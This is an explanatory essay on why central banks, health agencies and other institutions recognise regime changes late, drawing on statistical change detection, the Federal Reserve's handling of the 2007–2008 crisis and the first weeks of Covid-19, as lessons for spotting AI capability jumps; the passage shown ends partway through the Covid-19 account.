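# Why institutions recognise regime changes late, and what would let labs and governments recognise an AI capability jump in time

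## What a regime change is and how its recognition is delayed

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces a set of data, after which rules learned from earlier data stop working. Economists use the term for recessions and financial panics. It also applies when a new virus starts to spread, or when an army that used to hold exercises on a border begins to prepare an attack. Central banks, health agencies and intelligence services are responsible for noticing such changes, but they have often taken weeks, months and sometimes years to say that one had happened. The recognition delay is the time between a change and the responsible institution's statement that it has happened.

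Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses the same problem. When a new model does much better than anyone expected, its developer and the governments monitoring it have to decide whether the result is a one-off or the start of a lasting change.

### Four changes that begin alike

Suppose a quantity has risen by 2 every month. In month five it reaches 24 instead of the expected 18. The series could continue in several ways.

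| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pattern | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Outlier | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| One-off jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Regime change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 36 | 54 | 81 |

An outlier is a single odd reading, after which the series returns to its old path. After the one-off jump, the quantity stays 6 above that path but still grows by 2 a month, so a forecaster who corrects the level once can keep the old rule. After the change of slope, the forecaster has to add 8 a month instead of 2. In the bottom row, each reading is now one and a half times the one before, so adding a fixed amount each month no longer works. A forecaster who noticed the rise in month five and drew a steeper straight line would be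 4 too low in month six and 33 too low in month eight.

Outliers, jumps and changes of slope are patterns in data, whereas a regime change is a change in what produces the data. A lasting change of slope usually reflects a regime change, but not always. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 gets steeper at every step even though it follows the same doubling rule throughout, which is why analysts plot such quantities on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. The change may also come from the measuring instrument. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for researchers who study ozone trends, warns that new instruments can shift the average of a series with no change in the air. A regime change can also leave the slope unchanged. If readings of 9, 11, 10 and 10 are followed by 2, 18, 5 and 15, the average is still 10, but the readings vary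 much more, and people can no longer rely on each one being close to 10.

In AI, a capability jump is a one-off rise in what systems can do, above the previous trend line. An acceleration is a lasting increase in how fast capabilities improve. A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend line changes slope. A government has to catch up once after a jump, but after an acceleration it falls further behind every month unless it speeds up too.

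### Why the early data fit several readings

All four changes in the table look the same in month five. We can tell them apart in month six only if the measurements are accurate. If each reading can be off by 3 in either direction, a value of 29 fits a jump and a change of slope equally well, and 34 fits both a change of slope and compounding growth.

Official statisticians conventionally treat a major economic change as an outlier when it first appears at the end of a series. *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020), from the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, explains that they need further observations before they can reclassify it as a temporary change or a lasting shift in level. It also explains that treating the reading as a one-off assumes that the underlying trend has not moved. But Eurostat allowed statisticians who expected an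 effect on the trend to model a lasting shift straight away, and it recommended using economic information alongside the statistical criteria. In March 2020 everybody knew why the numbers were about to fall, and knowing the cause can substitute for months of data.

Often nobody knows the cause, or people disagree about whether there is one. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, argues that different forces can take over in a recession, for example when falling demand and rising unemployment begin to reinforce each other. A single bad quarter is compatible with this account, but also with the view he disputes, that a recession is only a run of unusually bad shocks and the line between recession and expansion is arbitrary.

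His figures also show why even a faultless observer would be slow. By Hamilton's count, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private American body whose committee dates US recessions, classed one quarter as an expansion, it classed the next as an expansion 95% of the time, leaving a 5% chance that a recession would begin. If a bad quarter is four times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, one bad quarter raises the probability of recession from 5% to about 17%. A second raises it to about 52%, assuming that a recession that has begun lasts through both, so half a year of bad news brings the observer only to about even odds.

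Changes of slope are even harder to detect. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, points out that the usual tests for a break in a trend exclude the last 15% of the observations, because the tests are unreliable near the end of a series. With ten years of monthly data, they cannot detect a break in the latest 18 months, the period a policymaker cares about. Relaxing the restriction does not help much. When van Norden ran such a test to within 5% of the end of simulated data that contained no break, it found one at the strictest of the usual significance levels more than twice as often as it should have.

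Other tests work near the end of a series, and van Norden calculated how long one of them would need to have at least an even chance of detecting faster growth in Canadian productivity, which had been growing by 1.4% a year. The test would need less than a year if the growth rate tripled, about six quarters if it doubled, and about five years if it rose by half. So a moderate change can go on for years before there is enough evidence to convince a sceptic.

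US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but professional forecasters hardly moved their long-run estimates until 1999 and then raised them sharply in 2000, according to work by Edge and colleagues that van Norden quotes. Faster judgements would not necessarily have been better. In September 2006, a model built to detect such shifts, whose estimates the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published, gave a probability well under 10% that productivity had been in a low-growth state in early 2006. By December 2008 the estimate for that same quarter was well over 95%, and by March 2010 it was under 60%.

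### Five steps at which time is lost

Ambiguous data explain only part of the delay. Between a change and a response, people have to complete five steps, and each can take longer than it should:

1. Observing: someone records a trace of the change.
2. Passing on: the record reaches the people whose job is to judge it.
3. Interpreting: those people work out whether it is an outlier, a jump or something that will last.
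4. Declaring: the institution states that the change has happened.
5. Acting: the institution, or someone who relies on it, does something differently.

The recognition delay covers everything up to and including the declaration. Economists have long used a coarser division, such as Milton Friedman's three lags in economic policy, quoted in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972): from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Splitting his recognition lag into four is useful because each part needs a different remedy. More sensors won't speed up a report that is sitting on a desk, and even a faster reporting line won't stop an official from misreading it.

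Public health has the best measurements of where delays occur, because some health agencies now date each step separately. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete early responses. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials detected 54% of the events on time, notified 71% on time and completed the response on time in 49%. Only 27% met all three targets. Detection took a median of 6 days, but 157 days in one case. The countries chose the events themselves, so these figures are not national averages.

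The obstacles also differed by step. Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Delays in notification arose most often in districts and states, where the most common obstacle was a failure to report. The most common obstacle to response was a lack of money and other resources to start the work. So a ministry that knew only the total delay would not have known whether to train nurses, fix reporting or set up an emergency fund.

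A process with several steps can often run late even when each step is usually on time. In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* assessed 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025 and found 85% on time at detection, 73% at notification and 83% at response. Half of the events met all three targets, which is close to the product of the three rates. Speeding up one step can also leave another as the main source of delay. In the Netherlands, a change in the law shortened the delay in reporting infectious diseases, and *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* found that the longest delay was then in identifying the disease.

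These health studies do not separately measure how long interpretation and declaration take. For a known disease, both can be short, because interpretation rests mostly on a laboratory result. These steps matter much more when the institution faces a kind of change it has not seen before.

### Delay against false alarms

An institution could cut its recognition delay to almost nothing by declaring a change at every odd reading, but most of those declarations would be false alarms. Each false alarm uses up money and attention and makes people take the next warning less seriously.

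*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated data. The average of a noisy series rises at reading 500, by too little to see in a plot. A running score climbs when the readings look more like the changed process than the old one, and an alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 readings after the change, which would be two months with daily data. With the threshold at 1, the method would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at reading 112.

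Moving the threshold only trades false alarms against delay. Better data can reduce both by making readings from before the change easier to tell apart from those after it. An institution can also choose this trade-off in advance with an alarm rule, which specifies the action to take when a particular indicator reaches a given reading. Without such a rule, people choose the threshold during the event, when they have reasons to prefer one answer.

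The NBER committee favours certainty over speed. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains that the committee waits long enough to avoid any doubt, and that it has not changed an announced date since it was created in 1978. This caution delays its announcements by 4 to 21 months. By the committee's own later dating, the recessions that began in July 1990 and February 2020 were already over when it announced their start, and the 2001 recession was in its last month when it was announced. Waiting for that much certainty is acceptable for a body that keeps a historical record, but it would be a poor standard for one that has to act. An institution that does both jobs can easily require the same certainty before making urgent decisions.

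### Leading and lagging indicators

The choice of indicator matters as much as the threshold. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. The OECD's *Leading indicators* describes measures designed to give early signals of turning points in the economy. These measures show the direction of short-term movements but not their size, so anyone who acts on them has incomplete information.

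Unemployment is the standard example of a lagging indicator. After the US recession ended in March 1991, the unemployment rate kept rising for 15 months, so an official who waited for it to fall would have recognised the recovery more than a year late. But whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the change one wants to recognise, and unemployment can lead at the start of a recession. NBER notes that it reached a low of 4.4% in May 2007 and had risen to 5.0% by December, the month economic activity peaked.

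### What a delay costs

The same delay does more harm when a quantity grows faster. If a quantity doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so an institution that recognises the change a year late faces a quantity eight times larger. A quantity that doubles every two years would be about 1.4 times larger after the same delay.

An acceleration adds a second problem, because plans still assume the old rate. Suppose the doubling time has fallen from eight months to four. A planner who trusts the old trend expects growth by a factor of 2.8 after one year and 8 after two, but the actual factors are 8 and 64. Preparations such as staff, laws and secure facilities take time to build, and they seldom double every four months. A quantity eight times larger than expected is not always eight times as dangerous, though, and some measures of AI are only loosely linked to harm.

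Frontier AI labs are the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models of their time. Governments depend on these labs for information because the labs can test and use a new model before anyone outside has access.

Public measurements come later and have gaps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, that METR publishes an estimate only once the model is public, and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A government that relies on these estimates therefore learns late what the labs have already built. The measure also has a limited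 range. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even with a larger set of tasks, METR added a notice in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

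## The Federal Reserve and the housing and credit crisis of 2007 and 2008

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee. The committee meets eight times a year to choose a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Lowering the target makes borrowing cheaper and supports spending and jobs, while raising it restrains inflation. The Fed's governors in Washington (up to seven) and the presidents of its twelve regional banks all join the discussion, but only five of the presidents vote at each meeting.

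The Fed publishes transcripts of these meetings after five years, so anyone can compare what members said in private with what the committee told the public. The transcripts for 2007 and 2008 cover two changes, the recession that began in December 2007 and the financial panic of September 2008, when lenders stopped trusting each other and even sound companies struggled to borrow. Members could suspect the recession without expecting the panic.

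### How mortgage losses could reach the banks

In the years before the crisis, US lenders gave more and more mortgages to subprime borrowers, people with poor credit. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) explains that banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on each pool in slices. The bottom slice absorbed the first 3% of losses and the middle slice the next 15 to 20%. Investors in the top slice lost money only if losses went beyond that, so rating agencies usually gave it their highest grade. Banks then pooled the riskier slices into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced those in turn. The top CDO slices often got high grades too.

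These grades relied on the assumption that few mortgages would default at the same time. Suppose each of 100 mortgages has a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 20 is less than one in a million. If the borrowers all default together or not at all, the average is still five defaults, but the "safe" slice takes losses one time in twenty. The actual correlation between defaults was between these extremes, and it rose when house prices fell across most of the country after 2006. Loss estimates based on earlier defaults then stopped working, which makes this a regime change in the strict sense.

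Investors could also insure against default by buying credit default swaps. The insurance company AIG sold many of them, so its customers' protection depended on its ability to pay. At their peak, the swaps outstanding worldwide covered debts with a face value of nearly $60 trillion.

### What the committee knew in 2005 and 2006

The committee held its most thorough discussion of housing before the crisis in June 2005, while prices were still rising. The five staff members who gave reports disagreed. One compared prices with rents and estimated that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%, while another thought that economic fundamentals could explain the rise. A third warned that a bubble could lead to a broad financial crisis. A fourth answered with simulations from the Fed's main economic model, but the model assumed that house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers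 richer or poorer, and it left out the effect of bank losses.

Some members were worried. Governor Susan Bies pointed out that adjustable-rate loans had gone from 16% to 50% of new mortgages within a year, and that lenders were passing the risks on to investors. The president of the Atlanta Fed reported that his supervisors saw the boom in parts of Florida as an accident waiting to happen. But several members found the staff reports reassuring, and by the end of the second day even Bies said she was not overly concerned, because banks had record profits and capital.

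By December 2006 the housing market had begun to decline. Bies warned that many mortgages in private securities were riskier than investors had thought. Ben Bernanke, who had become chairman that year, summed up the majority's view that about 15% of the economy was weak and the other 85% was healthy. This was a reasonable way to estimate the loss of spending, but housing's share of the economy did not show how much of the financial system's borrowing depended on mortgages.

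### From the first rate cuts to the failure of Lehman

In March 2007 Bernanke told Congress that he expected the damage from subprime lending to be contained. Funding markets seized up in August, and the committee began to cut interest rates at its September meeting. At that meeting the Fed's research director, David Stockton, admitted that much of what had happened in financial markets did not feed directly into the staff's models.

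The committee suspected a recession early. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) reports that on 9 January 2008 Bernanke told colleagues there were many indications of one, and that he feared it "might morph into something more serious". Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, argued that the Fed would have to do more. By the end of April, seven months before anyone officially declared a recession, the committee had cut its target interest rate from 4.25% to 2%. It then stopped cutting, partly because oil and food prices were pushing up inflation.

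On 7 September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of US mortgages. A Federal Reserve staff briefing of 11 September charted the share price of Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, and the cost of insuring banks' debt. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, and the Federal Open Market Committee met the next morning.

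### The meeting of 16 September 2008

Bernanke opened the meeting late. Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, was absent because AIG was now in difficulty as well. The opening of the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* shows that Bernanke asked for a single round of discussion to save time. Members therefore had to give their tentative views on interest rates before hearing everyone else.

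William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations, reported that share prices were down more than 4% around the world. Banks had paid as much as 6% for overnight money the day before, three times the committee's target, even though the Fed had put $70 billion into the market. It had added another $50 billion that morning.

The economic data were also poor. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008), unemployment had jumped 0.4 percentage points to 6.1% in August, industrial production had fallen sharply, and consumer spending had declined in June and July. Yet the staff hardly changed their forecast for the rest of 2008, still expecting slow growth in the fourth quarter, and lowered their 2009 forecast only slightly. Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014) quotes Stockton telling the committee that he saw no significant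 change in the basic outlook.

The committee had the information but was slow to interpret it. Some members even described the feedback loop that was about to take hold, in which a weak economy increases banks' losses, banks lend less, and the economy weakens further. Others thought house prices might soon fall more slowly, and most still expected a gradual recovery in 2009.

The committee voted 10–0 to keep the rate at 2%. In its public statement, it acknowledged the strains in financial markets but described both weaker growth and higher inflation as significant concerns. Privately, Bernanke thought the country was probably already in a recession, as Treasury & Risk reports, but he saw no reason to change the rate. According to The Hill's *Transcripts show Fed shock at ’08 collapse*, he also said it might take some time to understand the implications of the past week.

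At the same meeting, the committee also unanimously agreed to expand the arrangements through which foreign central banks could borrow dollars, and that evening the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The Fed was treating the panic as an emergency in funding markets but had not yet changed its view of the economy. A small rate cut would probably have made little difference that week, since banks were already paying far more than the target rate to borrow. The vote against a cut is therefore better evidence of what the committee believed than of harm it caused.

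The committee's view changed within weeks. A large money market fund lost money on Lehman's debt. Savers had considered such funds as safe as bank accounts, but investors now pulled out of them. The committee cut the rate to 1.5% on 8 October and to 1% at its late October meeting, where Yellen described the situation as "a serious global meltdown". On 16 December it set a target range of 0 to 0.25%. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Minutes* show that by then the committee's information pointed to a significant contraction and unemployment had reached 6.7%.

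### Early figures that showed growth

The Fed's mistake came partly from early data that overstated growth. In April 2008 the Commerce Department estimated that gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, had grown at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter. It later revised this to a decline. In late August it raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.9% to 3.3%, a figure it later lowered. The GDP figures available on 16 September therefore showed no quarter of decline in 2008. An observer who applied Hamilton's kind of calculation to GDP alone would have become more confident that the expansion was continuing.

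Early figures also understated the fall in output in the worst quarter. The first estimate for the last three months of 2008, published in January 2009, showed output falling at an annual rate of 3.8%. After revisions the fall was 8.3%, the sharpest since 1958. Early estimates miss turning points because statisticians have to fill in missing reports, often by assuming that recent trends have continued, which causes the largest errors just after a trend changes.

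Employment figures were clearer. Payrolls had peaked in December 2007, and the monthly reports for 2008 showed one loss after another. The NBER committee relied heavily on payrolls when it announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. The Fed's rate-setting committee had the same monthly reports and could have given more weight to jobs and less to GDP, though it is easier to judge which indicator to believe in hindsight.

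### What researchers found in the transcripts

To measure how much attention the Fed had paid to the risks that later caused the crisis, Golub and colleagues counted words in the transcripts of all the committee's meetings from 2003 to 2007. Terms related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times per meeting, while subprime mortgages, CDOs and credit default swaps hardly came up before 2007.

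They also searched the Fed's public documents, which numbered about 1,200 a year in the early 2000s and 1,500 a year from 2005 to 2007. From 2002 to 2004, only two to four a year dealt with subprime loans, mortgage-backed securities or how such securities are created, rising to about five to seven a year in 2005 and 2006. The number on subprime lending jumped to more than 40 in 2007. Almost no documents covered CDOs or credit default swaps before the crisis, and few did afterwards.

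The Fed had also seen a smaller version of the problem. In 1998 it had arranged a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose borrowing and complex contracts threatened its lenders. One governor told the committee it should study the episode, because reporters had known more about the fund than he had. From 1999 to 2006 members mentioned the episode only twice in meetings, both times in passing. Twelve of the 14,253 Fed documents published between 1998 and 2008 mentioned it.

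These counts need some caution. The researchers chose their search terms knowing which instruments had failed, and a committee that sets interest rates can be expected to talk more about inflation than about securities. Word counts also measure attention poorly once a crisis has begun. The researchers extended the counts to 2008 in a summary for the economics website VoxEU and found that mentions of CDOs and credit default swaps fell again that year, even though the danger was greatest then and members were busy responding to it. The counts are more convincing for the years before 2007, when the committee still had time to investigate.

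*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* applied topic modelling to transcripts from 2000 to 2008 to study how the committee connected the topics it discussed. This method sorts a text into themes by finding words that tend to occur together. Macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment in the economy as a whole, dominated throughout, while members discussed housing, subprime loans and the securities made from them in separate conversations. The published version, *Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017), adds that members generally interpreted uncomfortable facts positively. The researchers attribute both findings to the committee's frame, the set of ideas through which it made sense of events.

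The September 2008 minutes support the point about optimism, because hopeful signs in housing come directly after the description of the vicious circle. They fit less well with the claim that members never connected the parts of the crisis, since in that circle the economy and the banks weaken each other. But Fed staff write the minutes as a summary, and the Fed published these three weeks after the meeting, when the panic was obvious, so they may make the discussion look more coherent than it was.

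### Testing the explanations against the members who were worried

Researchers and commentators have offered at least four explanations for the delay. Each implies that the more worried members would have differed from the rest in a particular way.

| Explanation | Why the committee was slow | How worried members should have differed |
|---|---|---|
| Late data | Early figures showed growth | They had better figures |
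| Bubble doctrine | Members thought nobody could identify a bubble in time | They thought bubbles could be identified |
| Macroeconomic frame | Members kept housing, loans and securities apart | They had other training or experience |
| Consensus culture | Members with doubts gave way to the majority | They argued for action but had no effect |

In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong named five people who broadly understood the situation: Dudley, Yellen, Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed, and the governors Frederic Mishkin and Donald Kohn. The list is one reader's judgement, made with hindsight, but it allows a rough test.

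These five were more worried than their colleagues even though everyone had the same figures, so late data cannot explain the difference. Yellen's forecast was close to the staff's, with slightly less growth in 2008 and slightly more in 2009, according to her remarks of 16 September, reproduced in City A.M.'s *What Fed chair Yellen was saying the day after Lehman went bust*. Unlike the staff, she thought the economy was much more likely to do worse than forecast than to do better. She also used information that official statistics had not yet captured. She told the committee that plastic surgeons and dentists near San Francisco had noticed patients putting off treatment, the public radio station WCBE (2014) reported. Even so, nobody at the meeting predicted the deep downturn that followed, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2014). Better data might have persuaded the majority sooner,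 but Yellen's example suggests that the committee could have prepared for a worse outcome without changing its main forecast.

The bubble doctrine helps to explain why the warnings of 2005 led to so little. Alan Greenspan, the chairman until 2006, and Bernanke both held that a central bank could not reliably identify a bubble, that deliberately bursting one could do great harm, and that it was safer to limit the damage afterwards. The mild recession after technology shares collapsed in 2000 and 2001 seemed to prove them right, but those losses had fallen mainly on shareholders, while the losses on housing fell on banks and funds that had borrowed heavily. The doctrine cannot explain September 2008, because the bubble had already burst and, under the doctrine, that was when the Fed should respond forcefully.

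Yellen's record also complicates any explanation based on fixed beliefs. In 2005 she suggested that financial innovation was making housing a more attractive asset, and several colleagues praised her remarks, but three years later she was among the most worried officials.

She is also a macroeconomist, as are Kohn and Mishkin, which counts against the idea that macroeconomics itself blinded the committee. DeLong makes a similar argument in Equitable Growth's *Tuesday Focus* (2014), writing that his and his colleagues' macroeconomic framework led them to favour preparing for a huge intervention in 2008 and not worrying about inflation. A narrower version of the explanation holds up better. People who knew how banks worked seem to have found it easier to see how mortgage losses would spread. Rosengren had run bank supervision in Boston, Dudley had worked at an investment bank, and Bies, who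 had raised the alarm in 2005 and 2006, was a former banker.

The Fed employed many such people but seldom brought them into the committee's meetings. Golub and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2007, senior staff from its supervision division attended only the discussion of the hedge fund, the 2005 discussion of housing, and the last two meetings of 2007. In March 2008 Rosengren suggested inviting supervisors more often. The head of the division attended on 16 September, so the committee had access to this expertise by then, but the staff forecast still hardly changed.

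Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022), in *Economists in the 2008 financial crisis*, studied economists' working papers and concluded that academics were also slow to see the crisis, though they responded to it quickly. Some prominent macroeconomists warned of a different crisis, which never came. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* argues that their warnings distracted attention from the real danger. If the committee had acted on every warning from a respected economist, it would have spent part of its effort preparing for the wrong crisis.

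DeLong suspected that Bernanke's preference for consensus had also caused delay, and the format of the meetings gives this some support. Members spoke in turn from prepared remarks, so a concern could easily go unanswered. When Bies asked about the new mortgage securities in September 2005, Greenspan responded by proposing a coffee break. Members also relied on a shared staff forecast. About 60% of their references to it between 2005 and 2007 were supportive, and only 15% expressed disagreement or criticism.

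The vote of 16 September is harder to blame on consensus. BuzzFeed's *Fed Transcripts Reveal Who Knew 2008 Was Going to Be a Disaster* reports that Rosengren favoured a quarter-point cut, but neither he nor Yellen had a vote that year. Dudley was a member of staff, and Mishkin had left the Fed. Kohn was the only one of DeLong's five who could vote, and he voted to hold the rate. The voting record doesn't show whether he agreed with the decision or just went along with it. DeLong wondered whether a more domineering chairman would have done better, but Bernanke himself wanted to hold the rate. Greenspan, who did dominate the committee, was early to recognise faster productivity growth in the 1990s but missed the danger in housing.

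*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also provides direct evidence on conformity. It compares the committee's discussions before and after 1993, when members learned that the public would eventually be able to read their transcripts. After that date, members showed signs of conforming more but also of preparing better, and the second effect seemed stronger.

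The bubble doctrine and the separation of supervisors from rate-setters best explain why the Fed was unprepared before 2007. In 2008, misleading GDP figures and a forecast that did not properly account for bank losses made a mild slowdown look likely for too long. The Fed later changed its priorities. Kanelis, Kranzmann and Siklos (2025) used language models to analyse the committee's minutes from 1993 to 2022 and found more concern about financial stability after the crisis.

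### The Sahm rule and its signal in 2024

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, proposed an alarm rule for recessions. She wanted the government to send payments to households automatically as soon as a recession began, without waiting for officials to agree that there was one. The rule needs only the monthly unemployment rate:

*Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest such three-month average in the previous twelve months*

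The rule signals a recession when the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging over three months keeps one odd reading from triggering it, and comparing with a recent low lets the rule work whether unemployment is normally 4% or 6%.

On the figures available at the time, the rule would have signalled a recession in the spring of 2008, more than six months before the NBER announcement. By the meeting of 16 September, the indicator stood at about 1.1, more than twice the threshold. This would have made it harder for the staff to keep forecasting slow growth. The committee could not have used it to foresee the panic, and Bernanke already suspected a recession. The main benefit would have been an agreed point at which a suspected recession had to be declared.

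Sahm had chosen the threshold by looking at past recessions, and the rule had matched every US recession since 1970. Its first test on an unclear case came on 2 August 2024, when the government reported that unemployment had risen to 4.3% in July. Unemployment averaged 4.13% from May to July, and the lowest such average of the previous year was 3.60%, so the indicator reached 0.53.

The signal was a false alarm by the definition used here, and no recession followed. GDP grew at an annual rate of about 3% in the third quarter of 2024, unemployment ended the year at 4.1%, and the NBER has not dated a recession to that year. The Fed cut its rate by half a percentage point in September 2024, but rate cuts usually take many months to affect output, so the cut can hardly explain that quarter's growth.

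Sahm said at the time that she did not think the economy was in recession. In past recessions, unemployment had risen mainly because employers cut jobs. In 2024, much of the increase came from immigrants and other people entering the job market faster than employers hired them. The rule used only the unemployment rate, which rises in both cases. Checking whether payrolls were shrinking would have confirmed the signal in 2008, when they had been falling since the start of the year, and cast doubt on it in 2024, when they were still growing.

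## The first weeks of Covid-19

The Fed had no deadline for declaring a recession in 2008, but health agencies did have reporting deadlines when Covid-19 appeared in December 2019. The International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement among 196 countries, specified which outbreaks governments had to report to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, and how quickly. China also had a national computer system for reporting infectious diseases. It still took almost three weeks after its first public notice of the outbreak to confirm that the virus spread between people, and most governments did little until March 2020.

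### The duty to notify

Governments agreed the regulations in 2005, two years after the epidemic of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that China had been slow to report. An annex to the regulations contains a flow chart for officials. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* names four diseases that always require a report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event, including one of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

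1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. By 30 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had seen a cluster of severe pneumonia that did not respond to the usual treatment, and laboratory results suggested a virus like SARS. This evidence was enough to answer yes to the first two questions.

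The weakness of the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO is that it runs from the government's own assessment of the event, as WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains. The regulations also require local officials to report urgent events to the national level immediately, and the national level to assess them within 48 hours. If a city does not report an outbreak, neither the 48-hour nor the 24-hour period begins.

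WHO's own alarm is the public health emergency of international concern. The director-general decides whether to declare one after hearing from a committee of experts. In 2020 the alarm had no lower level for an outbreak that was worrying but still unclear.

### From the first patients to the word "pandemic"

| Dates | What happened | Step at which time was lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 27 December 2019 | Patients fell ill, and doctors in separate hospitals began to notice a pattern | Observing |
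| 27 December to 3 January | Hospitals told local officials, who kept the cases out of the national system | Passing on |
| 31 December to 20 January | Officials knew of the outbreak but did not conclude that it was spreading between people | Interpreting |
| 22 to 30 January | WHO's committee split, met again a week later and recommended declaring an emergency | Declaring |
| 30 January to 11 March | Most governments waited, until WHO called the outbreak a pandemic | Acting |

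Detection, the first step, went fairly well, given that pneumonia is common in December and there was no test for the new disease. On 24 December doctors sent a sample from a patient who was not improving to a private laboratory. According to Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), several laboratories had results that month suggesting a new virus, but these did not trigger a response that could have prepared the public. Wuhan's first public bulletin, on 31 December, described 27 cases. A later study, covered in Sixth Tone's *105 People Were Infected With COVID-19 by Dec. 31, Study Says*, put infections by that date at 105.

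### How Wuhan bypassed the reporting system

China started its direct reporting system in 2004 so that local leaders could not hold back bad news as they had during SARS. A hospital could enter a case on a computer, and officials in Beijing would see it within hours. Doctors could use the category "pneumonia of unknown etiology" for cases whose cause they could not identify.

The system had worked in 2013, when hospitals used it to report cases of a dangerous bird flu, under orders to do so within two hours of confirmation. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill about a traveller who arrives with a fever. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes how the system failed five months later. Hospitals answered to local Communist Party officials as well as to the health system, and over the years had come to ask these officials before reporting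 anything embarrassing. Local disease control offices had counted 25 cases by 30 December but did not enter them in the system. On 3 January a district official told a hospital that this was a special disease and that it should report cases only after its superiors said so.

Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, traces the problem to how China divides authority. Local disease control centres in practice reported to their own city or provincial governments, so having a fast connection to Beijing gave them no reason to use it. Gao Fu, head of the national disease control centre, first heard of the outbreak through social media on 30 December, after someone leaked two urgent notices from Wuhan's health commission. Official accounts differ on whether the province also reported the cluster that day.

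The bypass itself probably caused a delay of only a few days, because the leak made up for it. On 31 December Beijing sent experts to Wuhan, and WHO learned of the outbreak through an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, an alert on a website that tracks outbreaks, and the Wuhan bulletin, which WHO's office in China noticed. Local control over the information that followed did more lasting damage. The authorities reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues, and hospitals needed approval from city and provincial officials to confirm a case.

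### Three weeks of misreading

By the start of January, the main question was whether the virus was spreading between people, which would mean an epidemic, or only from animals at a seafood market where many of the first patients had been. Closing the market could stop spread from the animals there, and Wuhan closed it within a day.

There were already signs that the virus was spreading between people. In one family, a woman had visited the market and her husband and son had not, yet scans of all three showed similar damage. Good Authority reports that a local team knew on 30 December of a family with several infected members but still concluded that there were no clusters. Later studies linked only 55 to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market.

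From 3 January, the rules for confirming a case made such signs harder to see. Officials counted only patients with a link to the market, either through a visit of their own or through close contact with an infected visitor. This excluded anyone infected by a passing stranger or by someone who had never been to the market. As the virus spread further from the market, the rules excluded a larger share of patients. For most of the first half of January, Wuhan reported no new confirmed infections, and visiting experts heard that the illness was mild.

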